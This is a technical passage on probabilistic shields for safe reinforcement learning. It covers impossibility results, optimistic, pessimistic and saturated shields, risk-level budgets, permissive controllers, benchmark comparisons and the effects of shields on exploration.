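This argument depends on the limit being 0. A policy's violation probability equals V(s₀) plus the excess risks of its actions, added up over each run and averaged over all runs. Excess risks are never negative, so their total can be 0 only if every term is 0, and the shield can check that one action at a time. If the total can be as high as 0.5, the terms can be large in some branches as long as they are small in others, so checking one branch does not show whether the total is acceptable.

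At the other extreme, ν = 1, every policy is safe, and a shield that never intervenes has both guarantees.

### A coin toss that defeats every shield

The proof uses a model with five states and a limit of ν = 0.5. In the starting state, the agent's only action leads to one of two states, "heads" or "tails", with probability 0.5 each. In either state, the agent can take a harmless action, which ends the run safely, or a fatal action, which leads to the bad state. An agent might want to take a fatal action because it brings a large reward.

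Without randomising, the agent can follow four policies:

| After heads | After tails | Violation probability | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Harmless | 0.5 | Yes |
| Harmless | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose some shield has both strong guarantees, and we apply it to the unsafe policy in the last row. After heads, the agent proposes the fatal action.

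Suppose the same shield is applied to the policy that is fatal after heads and harmless after tails. After heads, the history and the proposed action are the same as before, so the shield replaces this action too. The shield therefore changes a safe policy, so it is not strongly permissive.

**If the shield leaves the fatal action after heads unchanged**, the agent reaches the bad state in half of all runs, which uses up the whole limit. To be strongly safe, the shield must then replace the fatal action after tails. It must also do so for the policy that is harmless after heads and fatal after tails, because the history and the proposed action after tails are the same. This policy is also safe, so the shield is again not strongly permissive.

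Since both cases contradict the assumption, no shield has both guarantees in this model.

The proof relies on a more general fact, that a shield allowing two policies must also allow any policy whose behaviour at each possible history matches one of the two. Heck and colleagues call this "history mixing". The two policies that are each fatal in only one branch are both safe, but mixing them produces the policy that is fatal in both. A shield that allows every safe policy therefore also allows this unsafe one.

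Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other limits by adding a random step before the coin toss. For ν = 0.1, for example, the run could end in a bad state with probability 0.05, end safely with probability 0.85 and continue to the coin toss with probability 0.1. An agent that ends in a bad state in one branch of the toss then has a violation probability of 0.1, and one that does so in both branches has a violation probability of 0.15.

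The theorem proves that such models exist for each ν, but not every model is like this. In the chain of four decisions, action B has a risk of 0.1 and action A has none. With ν = 0.1, a shield with memory can allow B once and block it afterwards. If the agent does not randomise, it can survive each step in only one way, so the history contains every risk it has taken. The shield therefore has both guarantees for such agents. The conflict arises when an agent can take optional risks in several branches, and each risk fits within the limit but together they exceed it.

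### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield with memory still has to make some assumption about the branches that did not occur. Heck and colleagues construct an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible there, and a pessimistic shield, which assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible. (*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses the same two words for assumptions about uncertain transition probabilities, which is a separate matter.)

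Let sₖ be the state at step k, dₖ the choice made there, and Pr(k) the probability of following the observed path as far as sₖ, given the choices along it. Q(s, d) is the average risk of the actions in choice d. The optimistic shield adds up the incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σ Pr(k) · (Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ))

The sum covers all the steps so far, including the choice the agent now proposes. The shield allows this choice if

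incurred risk ≤ ν − V(s₀)

The pessimistic shield needs the highest violation probability that any policy can produce from each state, V_max(s). Q_max(s, d) is the violation probability after choice d if every later action is the most dangerous one. The incurred safety measures how much safer the agent has been than the most dangerous policy:

incurred safety = Σ Pr(k) · (V_max(sₖ) − Q_max(sₖ, dₖ))

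The shield allows the proposed choice if

incurred safety ≥ V_max(s₀) − ν

If a choice fails its test, both shields replace it with one that uses only the safest actions.

V(s₀) plus the incurred risk is the violation probability of an agent that makes the observed choices on this path and acts as safely as possible everywhere else. V_max(s₀) minus the incurred safety is the violation probability if the agent instead acts as dangerously as possible everywhere else. The optimistic shield requires the first probability to be at most ν, and the pessimistic shield requires the second to be at most ν.

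### A worked example

Heck and colleagues illustrate both tests with the earlier three-state model, in which the risky actions in s₀ and s₁ each end in a bad state with probability 0.1. The run limit is again 0.2. The safest value is 0.1 in every state, and the highest violation probabilities are 0.271 in s₀, 0.19 in s₁ and 0.1 in s₂.

Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin in s₀ to decide between the risky action and the safe one. The risky action has a risk of 0.19 and the safe one has a risk of 0.1, so

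incurred risk = 0.5 · 0.19 + 0.5 · 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.045

The budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, so the optimistic shield allows the coin toss.

If the agent acts as dangerously as possible from s₁ on, the violation probability is 0.271 after the risky action and 0.19 after the safe one. This gives

incurred safety = 0.271 − (0.5 · 0.271 + 0.5 · 0.19) = 0.0405

The required amount is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071, so the pessimistic shield blocks the coin toss and makes the agent take the safe action.

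Following the agent into s₁ shows how the shields differ. Suppose the agent always proposes the risky action there. Under the optimistic shield, it arrives in s₁ by one of two paths:

- If the coin chose the risky action in s₀, the path has a probability of 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. The second risky action brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.45 · 0.09 = 0.0855.
- If the coin chose the safe action, the path has a probability of 0.5. The risky action in s₁ brings the incurred risk to 0.045 + 0.5 · 0.09 = 0.09.

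Both totals are below 0.1, so the shield allows the risky action on both paths. But each total leaves out the risk taken on the other path, and the agent's actual violation probability is 0.2305, above the limit of 0.2. Here, the agent's own randomness created the branches.

The pessimistic shield has made the agent take the safe action in s₀. This gives an incurred safety of 0.271 − 0.19 = 0.081, which is more than the required 0.071. The agent can then take any action, because even the most dangerous continuation has a violation probability of 0.19.

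### Weak guarantees

Each shield has one of the strong guarantees and a weak version of the other. The weak guarantees look only at the path that the run actually takes:

- **Weak safety:** at every point in a run, some safe policy would have made the same choices that took effect on this path.
- **Weak permissiveness:** the shield changes a choice only if some unsafe policy would have made the same choices on this path, including the proposed one.

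Heck and colleagues compare weak safety to presuming a policy innocent until proven guilty, and weak permissiveness to presuming it guilty until proven innocent.

The optimistic shield is strongly permissive because incurred risk never exceeds a policy's violation probability minus V(s₀), so a safe policy never exceeds the budget. The shield is only weakly safe, because its guarantee that the agent stays within the limit assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible in every other branch.

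This can be a very weak guarantee. In the coin-toss model, either fatal action has an incurred risk of 0.5, which is just within the limit, so the optimistic shield allows both and the agent is certain to reach the bad state. A model with 100 equally likely branches has the same problem at a limit of 0.01.

The pessimistic shield is strongly safe. If a choice passes the shield's test on any path, every policy that makes the same choices on that path is safe, whatever it does elsewhere. If no choice passes, the agent takes only the safest actions, and its violation probability is V(s₀), which is at most ν. However, the shield is only weakly permissive. In the model with 100 branches, it would block an agent whose choices are fatal in only one branch, even if the limit were 0.5.

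With ν = 0, both shields make the same decisions as the classical shield.

A ratio-rule shield can lack even the weak guarantees. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any δ and ν strictly between 0 and 1, the shield is not weakly safe in some model and not weakly permissive in another. The earlier single-choice examples, with δ = 0.5 and a limit of 0.1, show both failures. In one, the shield blocks a risk of 0.1 although every policy is safe, and in the other it allows a risk of 0.14 that no safe policy would take. At the extremes, δ = 0 makes the shield strongly permissive, and δ = 1 makes it strongly safe.

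The absolute rule can also lack weak safety. In the chain, with ε and ν both at 0.1, an absolute shield lets the agent take B twice in a row. The violation probability is then at least 0.19, whatever the agent does next. The optimistic shield blocks the second B because it would raise the incurred risk from 0.1 to 0.19. Shields that take earlier choices into account tend to be hard to compute, but the optimistic shield needs only a running total once V is known.

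| Shield | Safety | Permissiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Strong guarantee missing, weak guarantee holds | Strong |
| Pessimistic | Strong | Strong guarantee missing, weak guarantee holds |
| Ratio rule, 0 < δ < 1 | Can lack even the weak guarantee | Can lack even the weak guarantee |

### Saturated shields

The pessimistic shield is more restrictive than safety requires. In the coin-toss model, it blocks both fatal actions, although a shield could allow one of them and still be strongly safe. Heck and colleagues call a shield saturated if it is strongly safe and no other strongly safe shield allows all the same policies and at least one more.

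The coin-toss model has infinitely many saturated shields. For any number p between 0 and 1, one such shield allows the fatal action with probability up to p after heads and up to 1 − p after tails. Its highest possible violation probability is 0.5 · p + 0.5 · (1 − p) = 0.5, which equals the limit.

This shield is also saturated. Suppose another shield allows all the same policies and one more, which takes the fatal action after heads with a probability q greater than p. By history mixing, the new shield must also allow a policy that takes the fatal action with probability q after heads and 1 − p after tails. This policy's violation probability is 0.5 · (q + 1 − p), which is more than 0.5, so the new shield is not safe. The same argument works for tails.

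| Shield | Highest probability of the fatal action after heads | Highest probability of the fatal action after tails | Highest violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saturated, p = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, p = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Saturated, p = 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Optimistic | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each policy is a point on a graph with the probability of the fatal action after heads on one axis and after tails on the other. A policy is safe if the two probabilities add up to at most 1, so the safe policies fill a triangle. A saturated shield has a separate maximum for each branch, so the policies it allows fill a rectangle. A rectangle that stays inside the triangle cannot cover all of it and can touch the sloping side only with one corner. This corner is in a different place for each value of p.

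The designer must therefore choose which safe policies to give up. With p = 1, the agent can always take the fatal action after heads but never after tails. With p = 0.5, the rectangle is as large as possible and covers half of the triangle, but the shield blocks both policies that always take the fatal action in one branch. If the large reward comes only after heads, p = 1 is the better choice. However, designers usually compute a shield without the reward, and nothing else in this model favours one branch over the other. Heck and colleagues use records of the agent's behaviour to decide which choices to allow.

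The designer also can't wait until the coin has landed to decide. Suppose a shield starts by allowing only harmless actions and updates itself at every step, accepting a new choice if the enlarged shield would still be safe. After heads, the agent proposes the fatal action. Allowing it there and nowhere else is safe, so the shield accepts it. After tails, it would have accepted the other fatal action for the same reason. Heck and colleagues use this example to prove that such a procedure can allow unsafe policies, even though every shield it produces is safe.

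Saturated shields exist for every model and every ν that some policy can satisfy. The proof requires the axiom of choice in general, because there can be infinitely many histories and choices, but not for models without cycles. The optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield does. The pessimistic shield allows a choice only if all saturated shields do, and Heck and colleagues conjecture that the converse also holds.

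### Giving the shield the policy in advance

The impossibility proof relies on the shield not knowing what the agent would do in the other branch. A shield that received the whole policy before the run could compute the policy's violation probability. It could then leave the policy unchanged if that probability was at most ν, and otherwise allow only the safest actions. This would provide both strong guarantees in every model that has a safe policy.

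But it would also remove much of the reason for using a shield. Heck and colleagues stress that shields work for any policy, unlike methods that construct or certify a particular one. A learning agent keeps changing its policy, so every update would need a new check. The model would also have to include everything that influences the agent's choices, even details that don't affect safety, such as the destination of a drone's package. Watching earlier runs would not solve the problem, because the agent may have changed its behaviour in the other branch since it last went there.

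The agent can instead declare only a small part of its plans. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), the agent assigns a "violation budget" to each possible next state every time it acts. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. The method extends the 2025 shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues to models with uncertain transition probabilities.

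In the coin-toss model, the agent starts with a budget of 0.5. To take the fatal action after heads, it assigns a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails before the coin lands. The average is 0.5, so the shield accepts the assignment. The agent can then take the fatal action, which has a risk of 1, after heads but not after tails. To take it after tails instead, the agent swaps the two budgets. In effect, the agent rather than the designer chooses p.

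### Preserving the reward instead of every policy

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues state that their shield allows every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which covers shields as Heck and colleagues define them. Those shields receive no budgets for branches that do not occur. If the transition probabilities and safest values are known exactly, any safe policy can pass the shield by using its own violation probability in each possible next state as the budget for that state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is the policy's current violation probability, so they always fit the current budget.

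Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove instead that for every safe policy, the shield permits some policy with almost the same expected reward, though that policy may make different choices. This guarantee is weaker than leaving every safe policy unchanged, but it is enough for a designer who only wants the agent to perform well.

A small loss of reward can occur because the shield uses an upper bound on the safest values. The agent cannot assign a state a budget below this bound, even if its true risk there is lower. Suppose the bound is too high by at most 0.001, and is 0.099 below the run limit in the starting state. If the total reward of a run always lies between −B and B, the theorem limits the loss to

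2B · 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.099) = 0.02B

The theorem guarantees that the shield allows the best safe policy if the safest values are exact and the history in the shield's simplified model determines the full history. Without the second condition, the best safe policy might behave differently in situations that the simplified model treats as identical, and the shield could not verify that the policy is safe.

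The agent still has to find good budgets as well as good actions. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a heuristic to choose the budgets in their experiments, so the agent may not learn a policy with nearly the best safe reward, even though the theorem guarantees that one is available.

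## Which shields keep the whole run below a limit, and what do they cost?

A shield can enforce a run limit in three ways. It can fix the allowed actions for each state before the agent starts, include the remaining risk in the state, or start with only the safest actions and add others as the agent proposes them. If the model is correct, each method keeps a run's violation probability at or below ν whatever the agent does. The methods differ in which safe policies they block, what they require of the agent and how much they store.

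### Permissive controllers

A permissive controller lists one or more allowed actions for each state and lets the agent choose among them. It is safe if every policy that uses only the listed actions has a violation probability of at most ν. Such a controller is in effect a pre-shield without memory, although researchers studied permissive controllers before the term "probabilistic shield" existed.

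A given list of blocked actions is easy to check. The designer removes them from the MDP and computes the highest violation probability that the remaining actions permit, using a maximum instead of a minimum in the recursion. Some policy that looks only at the current state reaches this maximum, so the check also covers agents that use the history or change their policy during a run.

Choosing the list is much harder, because an action that is acceptable alone may be unacceptable together with another. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, give an example with two decisions and a limit of 0.3. The agent picks a or b in one state, and c or d in another. Picking a and c gives a violation probability of 0.36, while the other three combinations are safe. Every action is therefore part of some safe policy, but a controller that allows all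 four also allows a with c. Blocking either a or c prevents this, but also rules out a safe policy that uses the blocked action.

The designer could instead store the forbidden combinations, but Junges and colleagues prove that their number can grow exponentially with the number of states. Their proof uses a row of states that leads to a bad state. In each state of the row, the agent can move on with certainty or take an action that leaves the row for good with probability 0.5. They set the limit so that a policy becomes unsafe once it moves on with certainty in half of the states. With 20 states, there are 184,756 ways to choose that half, each a separate forbidden combination.

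*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) treats the choice of a list as an optimisation problem. The designer sets a penalty for blocking each action, higher for actions the agent is more likely to need. The task is to find a safe controller with the lowest total penalty. The method also handles models in which part of the environment acts as an opponent.

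This problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value and the aim is to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Suppose a dispatcher sends a drone to one of 50 streets at random, and each street has a shortcut with its own crash risk. Allowing a shortcut with risk r raises the worst-case violation probability by r/50. The risks are the weights, the penalties for blocking are the values, and the weight limit is 50ν. A fast way to find the best list would therefore also solve every knapsack problem quickly.

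A controller that randomises what it offers avoids the difficulty in this example, because it can offer the last shortcut on just enough flights to reach the limit. Dräger and colleagues prove that randomised controllers are strictly more powerful than fixed lists, but also that finding the best randomised controller is still NP-hard in general.

In practice, the controllers are computed with mixed-integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimisation problems in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The solver finds better controllers as it runs, so a designer who is short of time can stop it early and use the best one so far.

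Junges and colleagues combine permissive controllers with learning. In their example, a robot crosses a room while a janitor moves about at random. The robot has to keep the probability of meeting the janitor low, and it also wants a cheap route, but it discovers what each surface costs only by driving over it. The method has three steps:

1. Compute a safe permissive controller.
2. Let the robot explore within it until it has found the cheapest policy the controller allows.
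3. Exclude that policy, compute a new safe controller and repeat.

The loop ends when the cost is low enough, or when known lower bounds on the costs rule out a safe policy with a lower cost. Repeating the search makes up for the policies that any single controller blocks, but each round requires another hard optimisation and more exploration.

Once computed, a permissive controller is only a table of allowed actions, so using it takes almost no computation. However, it cannot take into account what has already happened in the run. In the chain of four decisions, where action B has a risk of 0.1, a limit of 0.1 lets the controller allow B in only one state. It must block B in the other states, even if the agent has taken no risk so far.

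### Making the remaining risk part of the state

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues give the agent this flexibility by building the violation budgets described earlier, here called risk levels, into the MDP. Each state of the new model is a pair (s, q), where s is the original state and q is the highest violation probability permitted from there on. A run starts in (s₀, ν).

At every step the agent chooses a probability distribution v over actions and a risk level α(s′) for every possible next state s′. The shield accepts the choice if it meets two conditions:

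α(s′) ≥ β(s′) for every s′

Σ v(a) · P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) ≤ q, summed over all actions a and next states s′

Here β is an upper bound on the safest value. If the environment then moves to s′, the new state is (s′, α(s′)). The first condition prevents the agent from committing to a level of safety that it may be unable to reach. The second requires the average of the new risk levels to be no higher than the old one. Because β is 1 in a bad state, the full probability of an immediate violation counts toward that average.

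This example uses the same chain, with a limit of 0.2 and an agent whose goal is to take B as often as possible. Here β equals the safest value, which is 0 outside the bad state.

| State | Level on arrival | What the agent does | Level if it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0.2 | B | 0.111 |
| S1 | 0.111 | B | 0.0123 |
| S2 | 0.0123 | B with probability 0.123, otherwise A | 0 |
| S3 | 0 | A | 0 |

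If the agent chooses B in S0, it needs 0.1 · 1 + 0.9 · α(S1) ≤ 0.2, so it can set α(S1) to at most 0.111. This is slightly more than the 0.1 left after subtracting the risk of B, because only 90% of runs reach S1. The total violation probability is then exactly 0.2. To save its risk for later, the agent can instead choose A in S0 and reach S1 with the full 0.2.

The guarantee follows by induction on the number of steps. Over zero steps, an agent that is not already in a bad state has a violation probability of 0, which is at most q. Suppose the violation probability over n steps is at most q for every pair (s, q). The probability over n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities from the possible next states. This is at most the average of their levels, which the second condition keeps at or below q. The bound therefore holds for every n, so it also holds over unlimited time, and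 in the starting state it equals ν.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state the theorem for policies that depend only on the pair (s, q). The induction requires only that the two conditions hold at each step, so it also covers an agent that updates its policy during a run.

The method requires a finite MDP, and the designer must know the probabilities of everything that affects safety. The bound β must be no higher than ν in the starting state, and it must pass the test described earlier for upper bounds, so that the agent always has an acceptable choice. The guarantee that the agent loses almost no reward by using the shield also requires some policy to have a violation probability strictly below ν. If the safest policy's violation probability is exactly ν, any overestimate in the starting state puts β above ν, and the designer cannot build the shield.

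The agent also faces a harder learning problem. It used to choose only among a few actions, but now it must also choose a risk level for every next state. To fit this into a standard learning algorithm, the implementation works with pairs of actions. If the first action is within the permitted risk, the agent takes it. If only the second is, the shield mixes the two and gives the first as much probability as the limit allows. The 12.3 percent chance of B in S2 is such a mixture. If neither action is within the permitted risk, the shield uses a weighted average of the acceptable mixtures.

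### Experiments with risk levels

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the shield with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in six environments.

| Environment | States in the safety model | Run limit ν | Steps per episode | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 40 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, small grid | 81 | 0.05 | 100 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, large grid | 900 | 0.05 | 250 | 100,000 |
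| Bridge crossing, two versions | 400 each | 0.01 | 600 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man, one ghost | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 500,000 |

In the colour bomb grids, the agent has to reach a coloured zone without stepping on a bomb, and one move in ten goes in a different, random direction. In the bridge environments, it has to get past a field of lava. The streaming agent must keep a data buffer from running empty, but may use its fast download mode at most 20 times in 40 steps.

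The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every environment. In the colour bomb and bridge environments, it also reached the maximum reward of 1 or came very close. It usually learned slightly more slowly than PPO without a shield. In the bridge environments it was much slower, because it had to find the longer route around the danger, while an unshielded agent can head straight for the goal.

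The researchers also ran PPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimisation, two common methods that add a safety constraint to the learning objective. Both appeared to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every environment. With the limit relaxed to 0.5, constrained policy optimisation roughly matched the best policy in media streaming and the small bomb grid, though it took far longer. PPO-Lagrangian still failed to converge in either environment.

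The comparison favours the shield because it starts with exact safety probabilities, while the other two methods have to learn what is dangerous from their own violations. These results are therefore not a reason to prefer the shield when the designer has no model from which to compute those probabilities.

A run limit applies to each episode separately, so a long training period can still include many violations. At a limit of 0.01, for example, Pac-Man could be captured in five of 500 episodes on average without breaking the guarantee. The same is true of the other shields in this section.

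### Adding choices one at a time

Carrying risk levels requires an agent that can set them. Heck and colleagues avoid this requirement with a shield that needs only a record of the agent's choices, each stored with the history in which the agent proposed it. The shield starts by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through the recorded choices one by one. For each choice, it computes the highest violation probability that any allowed policy could have if the choice were added, and it accepts the choice only if that probability is at most ν.

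The test uses a recursion over histories instead of states. Let W(h) be the highest violation probability that the shield permits after history h. If the shield has accepted no choices after h, W(h) is the safest value of the current state. If it has, W(h) is the largest of that value and the following average for each accepted choice d:

Σ d(a) · P(s, a, s′) · W(h, d, a, s′), summed over all actions a and next states s′

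Here d(a) is the probability of action a under the choice d, and (h, d, a, s′) is the history one step later. The recursion ends because the list is finite and each step lengthens the history. The shield is safe exactly when W is at most ν at the start of the run.

The three-state model from earlier, with its optional risks in s₀ and s₁ and a limit of 0.2, shows the procedure at work.

| Recorded choice | Worst violation probability if accepted | Decision |
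|---|---|---|
| Risky action in s₀ | 0.19 | Accept |
| Risky action in s₁, after the risky one in s₀ | 0.271 | Reject |
| Risky action in s₁, after the safe one in s₀ | 0.19 | Accept |

This shield lets the agent take either risky action but never both, which no constant δ can achieve in this model. The third entry does not raise the total, because an agent that took the safe action in s₀ cannot also have taken the risky action there. When chance creates the branches, as in the coin-toss model, the risks of the branches do add up.

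For any list, at least one saturated shield (a safe shield that cannot allow any more policies) makes the same decisions as this one on every entry. The shield therefore never rejects a choice unnecessarily, given what it has already accepted. But the order of the list matters a lot. In the coin-toss model with a limit of 0.5, the first fatal action on the list uses up the whole limit. If the large reward follows heads but the first entry comes from tails, the shield permanently blocks the more useful action. Heck and colleagues suggest using another shield to filter the early entries.

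If an agent randomises, the shield can also allow any mixture of choices that it has accepted after the same history, because a mixture is never more dangerous than the most dangerous choice in it.

### Why updates have to wait for the end of a run

The designer can build the whole shield from an existing log, which Heck and colleagues call offline construction, or let it grow while the agent runs, which they call online construction. (Online shielding in the sense of Könighofer and colleagues, which computes risks just before they are needed, is a different technique.)

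The online version of the shield allows only the safest actions in the first episode. It blocks the agent's other proposals but records them. After the episode, it tests the recorded proposals, and from the next episode on it allows those that pass. The shield therefore blocks every new choice that is not among the safest the first time the agent tries it, even if allowing it would be harmless.

Accepting the choice immediately would be unsafe, as the coin-toss model showed. Each fatal action passes the test if we assume the other branch is harmless. Each calculation is correct for its own shield, but the coin determines which shield the agent follows, so the agent reaches the bad state with probability 1.

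If the shield is updated only between episodes, the same shield applies throughout an episode, whichever way the coin lands. The first episode has a violation probability of 0. If the coin lands heads and the agent proposes the fatal action, the shield accepts it for the next episode, which has a violation probability of at most 0.5. If the coin lands tails in a later episode, the shield rejects the other fatal action, because accepting it would raise W to 1.

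The risk levels of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this problem, because the agent sets them before the coin lands.

### Comparing the shields

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone delivery tasks and the power management model. They used three agents with fixed policies in each model. A greedy agent ignored safety, a timid one had learned to prefer safe choices, and a third chose at random. With three run limits per model, this gave 36 combinations. The researchers measured the violation probability and the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed over the first 50 steps.

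The table gives both figures for the greedy agent, at one limit per model.

| Model and limit | No shield | Classical | Difference rule | Online | Offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0.125 | 0 / 2% | 0 / 2% | 0.100 / 20% | 0.100 / 20% |
| Power management, 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% | 0.050 / 85% |
| Small drone model, 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% | 0.200 / 66% |
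| Large drone model, 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% | 0.200 / 74% |

In the corridor, the online shield allowed ten times as many choices as the classical shield by letting the violation probability rise to the limit. In power management, where the difference rule had no effect, the online shield brought the greedy agent's violation probability below 0.05 and still allowed 84 percent of its choices. The offline shields, which Heck and colleagues built from a million recorded steps, were only slightly more permissive in most cases. A designer without any data can therefore start with the online shield and usually give up little permissiveness.

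The ratio shield gave the same results as the classical shield in all 36 combinations. Every model starts in a state with a safest value of 0. The ratio rule allows only riskless actions there, and these lead only to other such states, so the agent never reaches a state where δ makes a difference. The benchmarks therefore test the ratio rule only at its strictest and don't show how it compares when some risk is unavoidable.

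The optimistic and pessimistic shields did little better. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical shield allowed, and the optimistic one often failed to protect the agent. With the optimistic shield, the random agent in the corridor reached the pit with probability 0.73 at every limit, the same as without a shield. In the large drone model with a limit of 0.2, the greedy agent had a violation probability of 0.586.

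### Where the difference rule did better

In nine of the 24 combinations where the difference shield met the run limit, it also allowed more choices than the online shield, although one gap was only 0.1 percentage points. Eight of the nine occurred at the loosest limit, 0.2. For example, with the greedy agent in the large drone model, the difference shield allowed 92 percent of choices and the online shield allowed 73 percent.

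Some of these agents hardly needed a shield. Without one, the timid agent in the small drone model has a violation probability of 0.014. At a limit of 0.2, the difference shield allowed all of its choices, while the online shield blocked 19 percent and the offline shield 14 percent.

In the offline case, if the log comes from the unshielded agent, the shield must have blocked the remaining 14 percent of choices because they followed histories that were missing from the log even after a million steps. These choices cannot have failed the safety test, because if a fixed policy is safe, accepting all of its recorded choices gives a worst violation probability no higher than the policy's own.

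The same weakness is clearer with the random agent, because it rarely repeats a history. In the small drone model, the online shield allowed 72 percent of the agent's choices at every limit, no more than the classical shield. The difference shield allowed 84 percent but met only the loosest of the three limits, and the difference rule did not guarantee that it would meet any of them.

### Doing without the history

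One remedy is to store each accepted choice with only the current state, not the history. Heck and colleagues call this a memoryless shield. For an agent that does not randomise, it has the same form as a permissive controller, but they build it from recorded behaviour and test one choice at a time, which avoids the NP-hard search for the best list of allowed choices.

A memoryless shield learns faster because one observation applies to every later visit to the same state. But permission for a risky action also applies to every visit. If the agent can return to the state, the worst allowed policy may repeat the action until it ends in a violation. In that case, the shield has to reject the action, however small its risk.

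This may explain why the results vary so much between models. In the large drone model, the memoryless shield allowed no more than the classical shield for any agent or limit. In the small drone model, with the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, it allowed 24 percent of choices, while the offline shield with memory allowed 66 percent. But in power management it was often the best of the safe shields. With the random agent and a limit of 0.2, it allowed every choice, while the online shield allowed 83 percent. Where the battery only runs down, the agent cannot return to an earlier charge level to repeat a risk.

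Heck and colleagues also outline a compromise, a shield that remembers only the last few steps, but leave its detailed study to future work.

### Time, memory and data

Computing the safest values took less than a second per model. The table shows the downsides of using the shields with the greedy agent at a limit of 0.2, as ranges over the four models. The speeds include the time spent simulating the environment.

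| Shield | Decisions per second | Extra memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2,200–2,900 | 1–11 |
| Difference rule | 2,200–3,000 | 1–14 |
| Online | 700–1,800 | 72–432 |
| Offline | 1,600–2,300 | 40–391 |
| Memoryless | 1,200–2,500 | 27–194 |

The online shield is the slowest because it keeps testing new choices. Both the online and offline shields also solve a small linear program at each decision to check whether the agent's choice is a mixture of accepted ones. Even so, 700 decisions per second is fast enough for most robots.

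This figure is for episodes of 50 steps. Longer histories take longer to process, and with 200-step episodes the online shield made about 300 decisions per second in the small drone model. The shield gets faster as it runs because it has fewer new choices to test. In the same model, its average speed rose from about 500 decisions per second over the first 63,000 steps to 800 over two million.

Memory use depends much more on how many different histories the shield has stored than on the size of the model. The online shield needed 432 MB for the small drone model (1,859 states) but only 99 MB for the large one (about 87,000 states). No shield needed more than 500 MB.

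In most cases, the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 steps, or 800 episodes of 50 steps. The greedy agent in the small drone model needed more. At the speeds above, a simulator runs 40,000 steps in under a minute. A delivery drone that makes 20 flights a day would need 40 days, and its shield would be stricter than necessary for much of that time.

All of these figures come from small problems. The corridor has 15 states, and even the large drone model is far smaller than the 10¹²-state Pac-Man maze that Jansen and colleagues handled with a threshold shield. The number of possible histories can grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so a shield that allows risk only after histories it has already recorded may stay close to its strict starting point on long missions. The fixed policies also made the task easier. A learning agent keeps changing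 its choices, and even a small change in its probabilities can produce a history that the shield has never recorded.

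## How does the threshold affect exploration and learning?

In principle, a stricter shield cannot raise the highest reward an agent could achieve. If the shield falls back on the safest actions, raising the absolute threshold ε only adds allowed actions, so any policy possible under a strict shield is also possible under a looser one or without a shield. But an agent has limited time to learn and may not find the best policy available. A shield that removes bad options can bring it closer to that policy, and in several experiments shielded agents earned more reward than unshielded ones.

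### How blocking actions can speed up learning

A violation often ends the episode, so the agent learns nothing about what comes after it. Suppose a robot has to pass five crossings to reach its only reward, and at each crossing one of two moves causes a collision. A robot that chooses at random reaches the reward in one episode out of 32 on average. With ten crossings, it does so in one out of 1,024. If a shield blocks the moves that cause collisions, the robot reaches the reward in its first episode.

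Könighofer and colleagues observe that shielding often reduces how much experience an agent needs, especially when rewards are rare. They add that the agent doesn't have to learn anything the shield already enforces, so the designer can use a simpler reward.

Early failures can also keep an agent from exploring. Rieder and colleagues trained agents to cross a frozen lake with holes in it, where each move has a 5 percent chance of slipping in another direction. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 point for falling into a hole. Without a shield, it learned to stay in the safe area near the start and never mastered the task. With a shield at ε = 0.075, it learned to reach the goal. Similarly, the car that Bouton and colleagues trained with a high collision penalty never left its starting position.

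### How a shield can hold an agent back

A strict shield may block the only good route. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* warns that an overly conservative shield can, in the extreme, prevent all exploration. Jansen and colleagues suggest that accepting small short-term risks may even reduce long-term risk, because the agent explores more efficiently.

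Shielded agents also get little experience of danger. Könighofer and colleagues note that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalise. An agent that has never flown into a wall has no reason to avoid walls, and may fly into one once the shield is removed. The designer can train an agent to manage without a shield by penalising risky actions, which Könighofer and colleagues list as an optional addition to shielding. But this changes the agent's objective, so it may also change the best policy.

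With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm has to treat blocked actions correctly. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. (The Q in its name refers to this estimate, not the action risk.) After each step, it updates the estimate using the reward it received and the best estimate in the next state.

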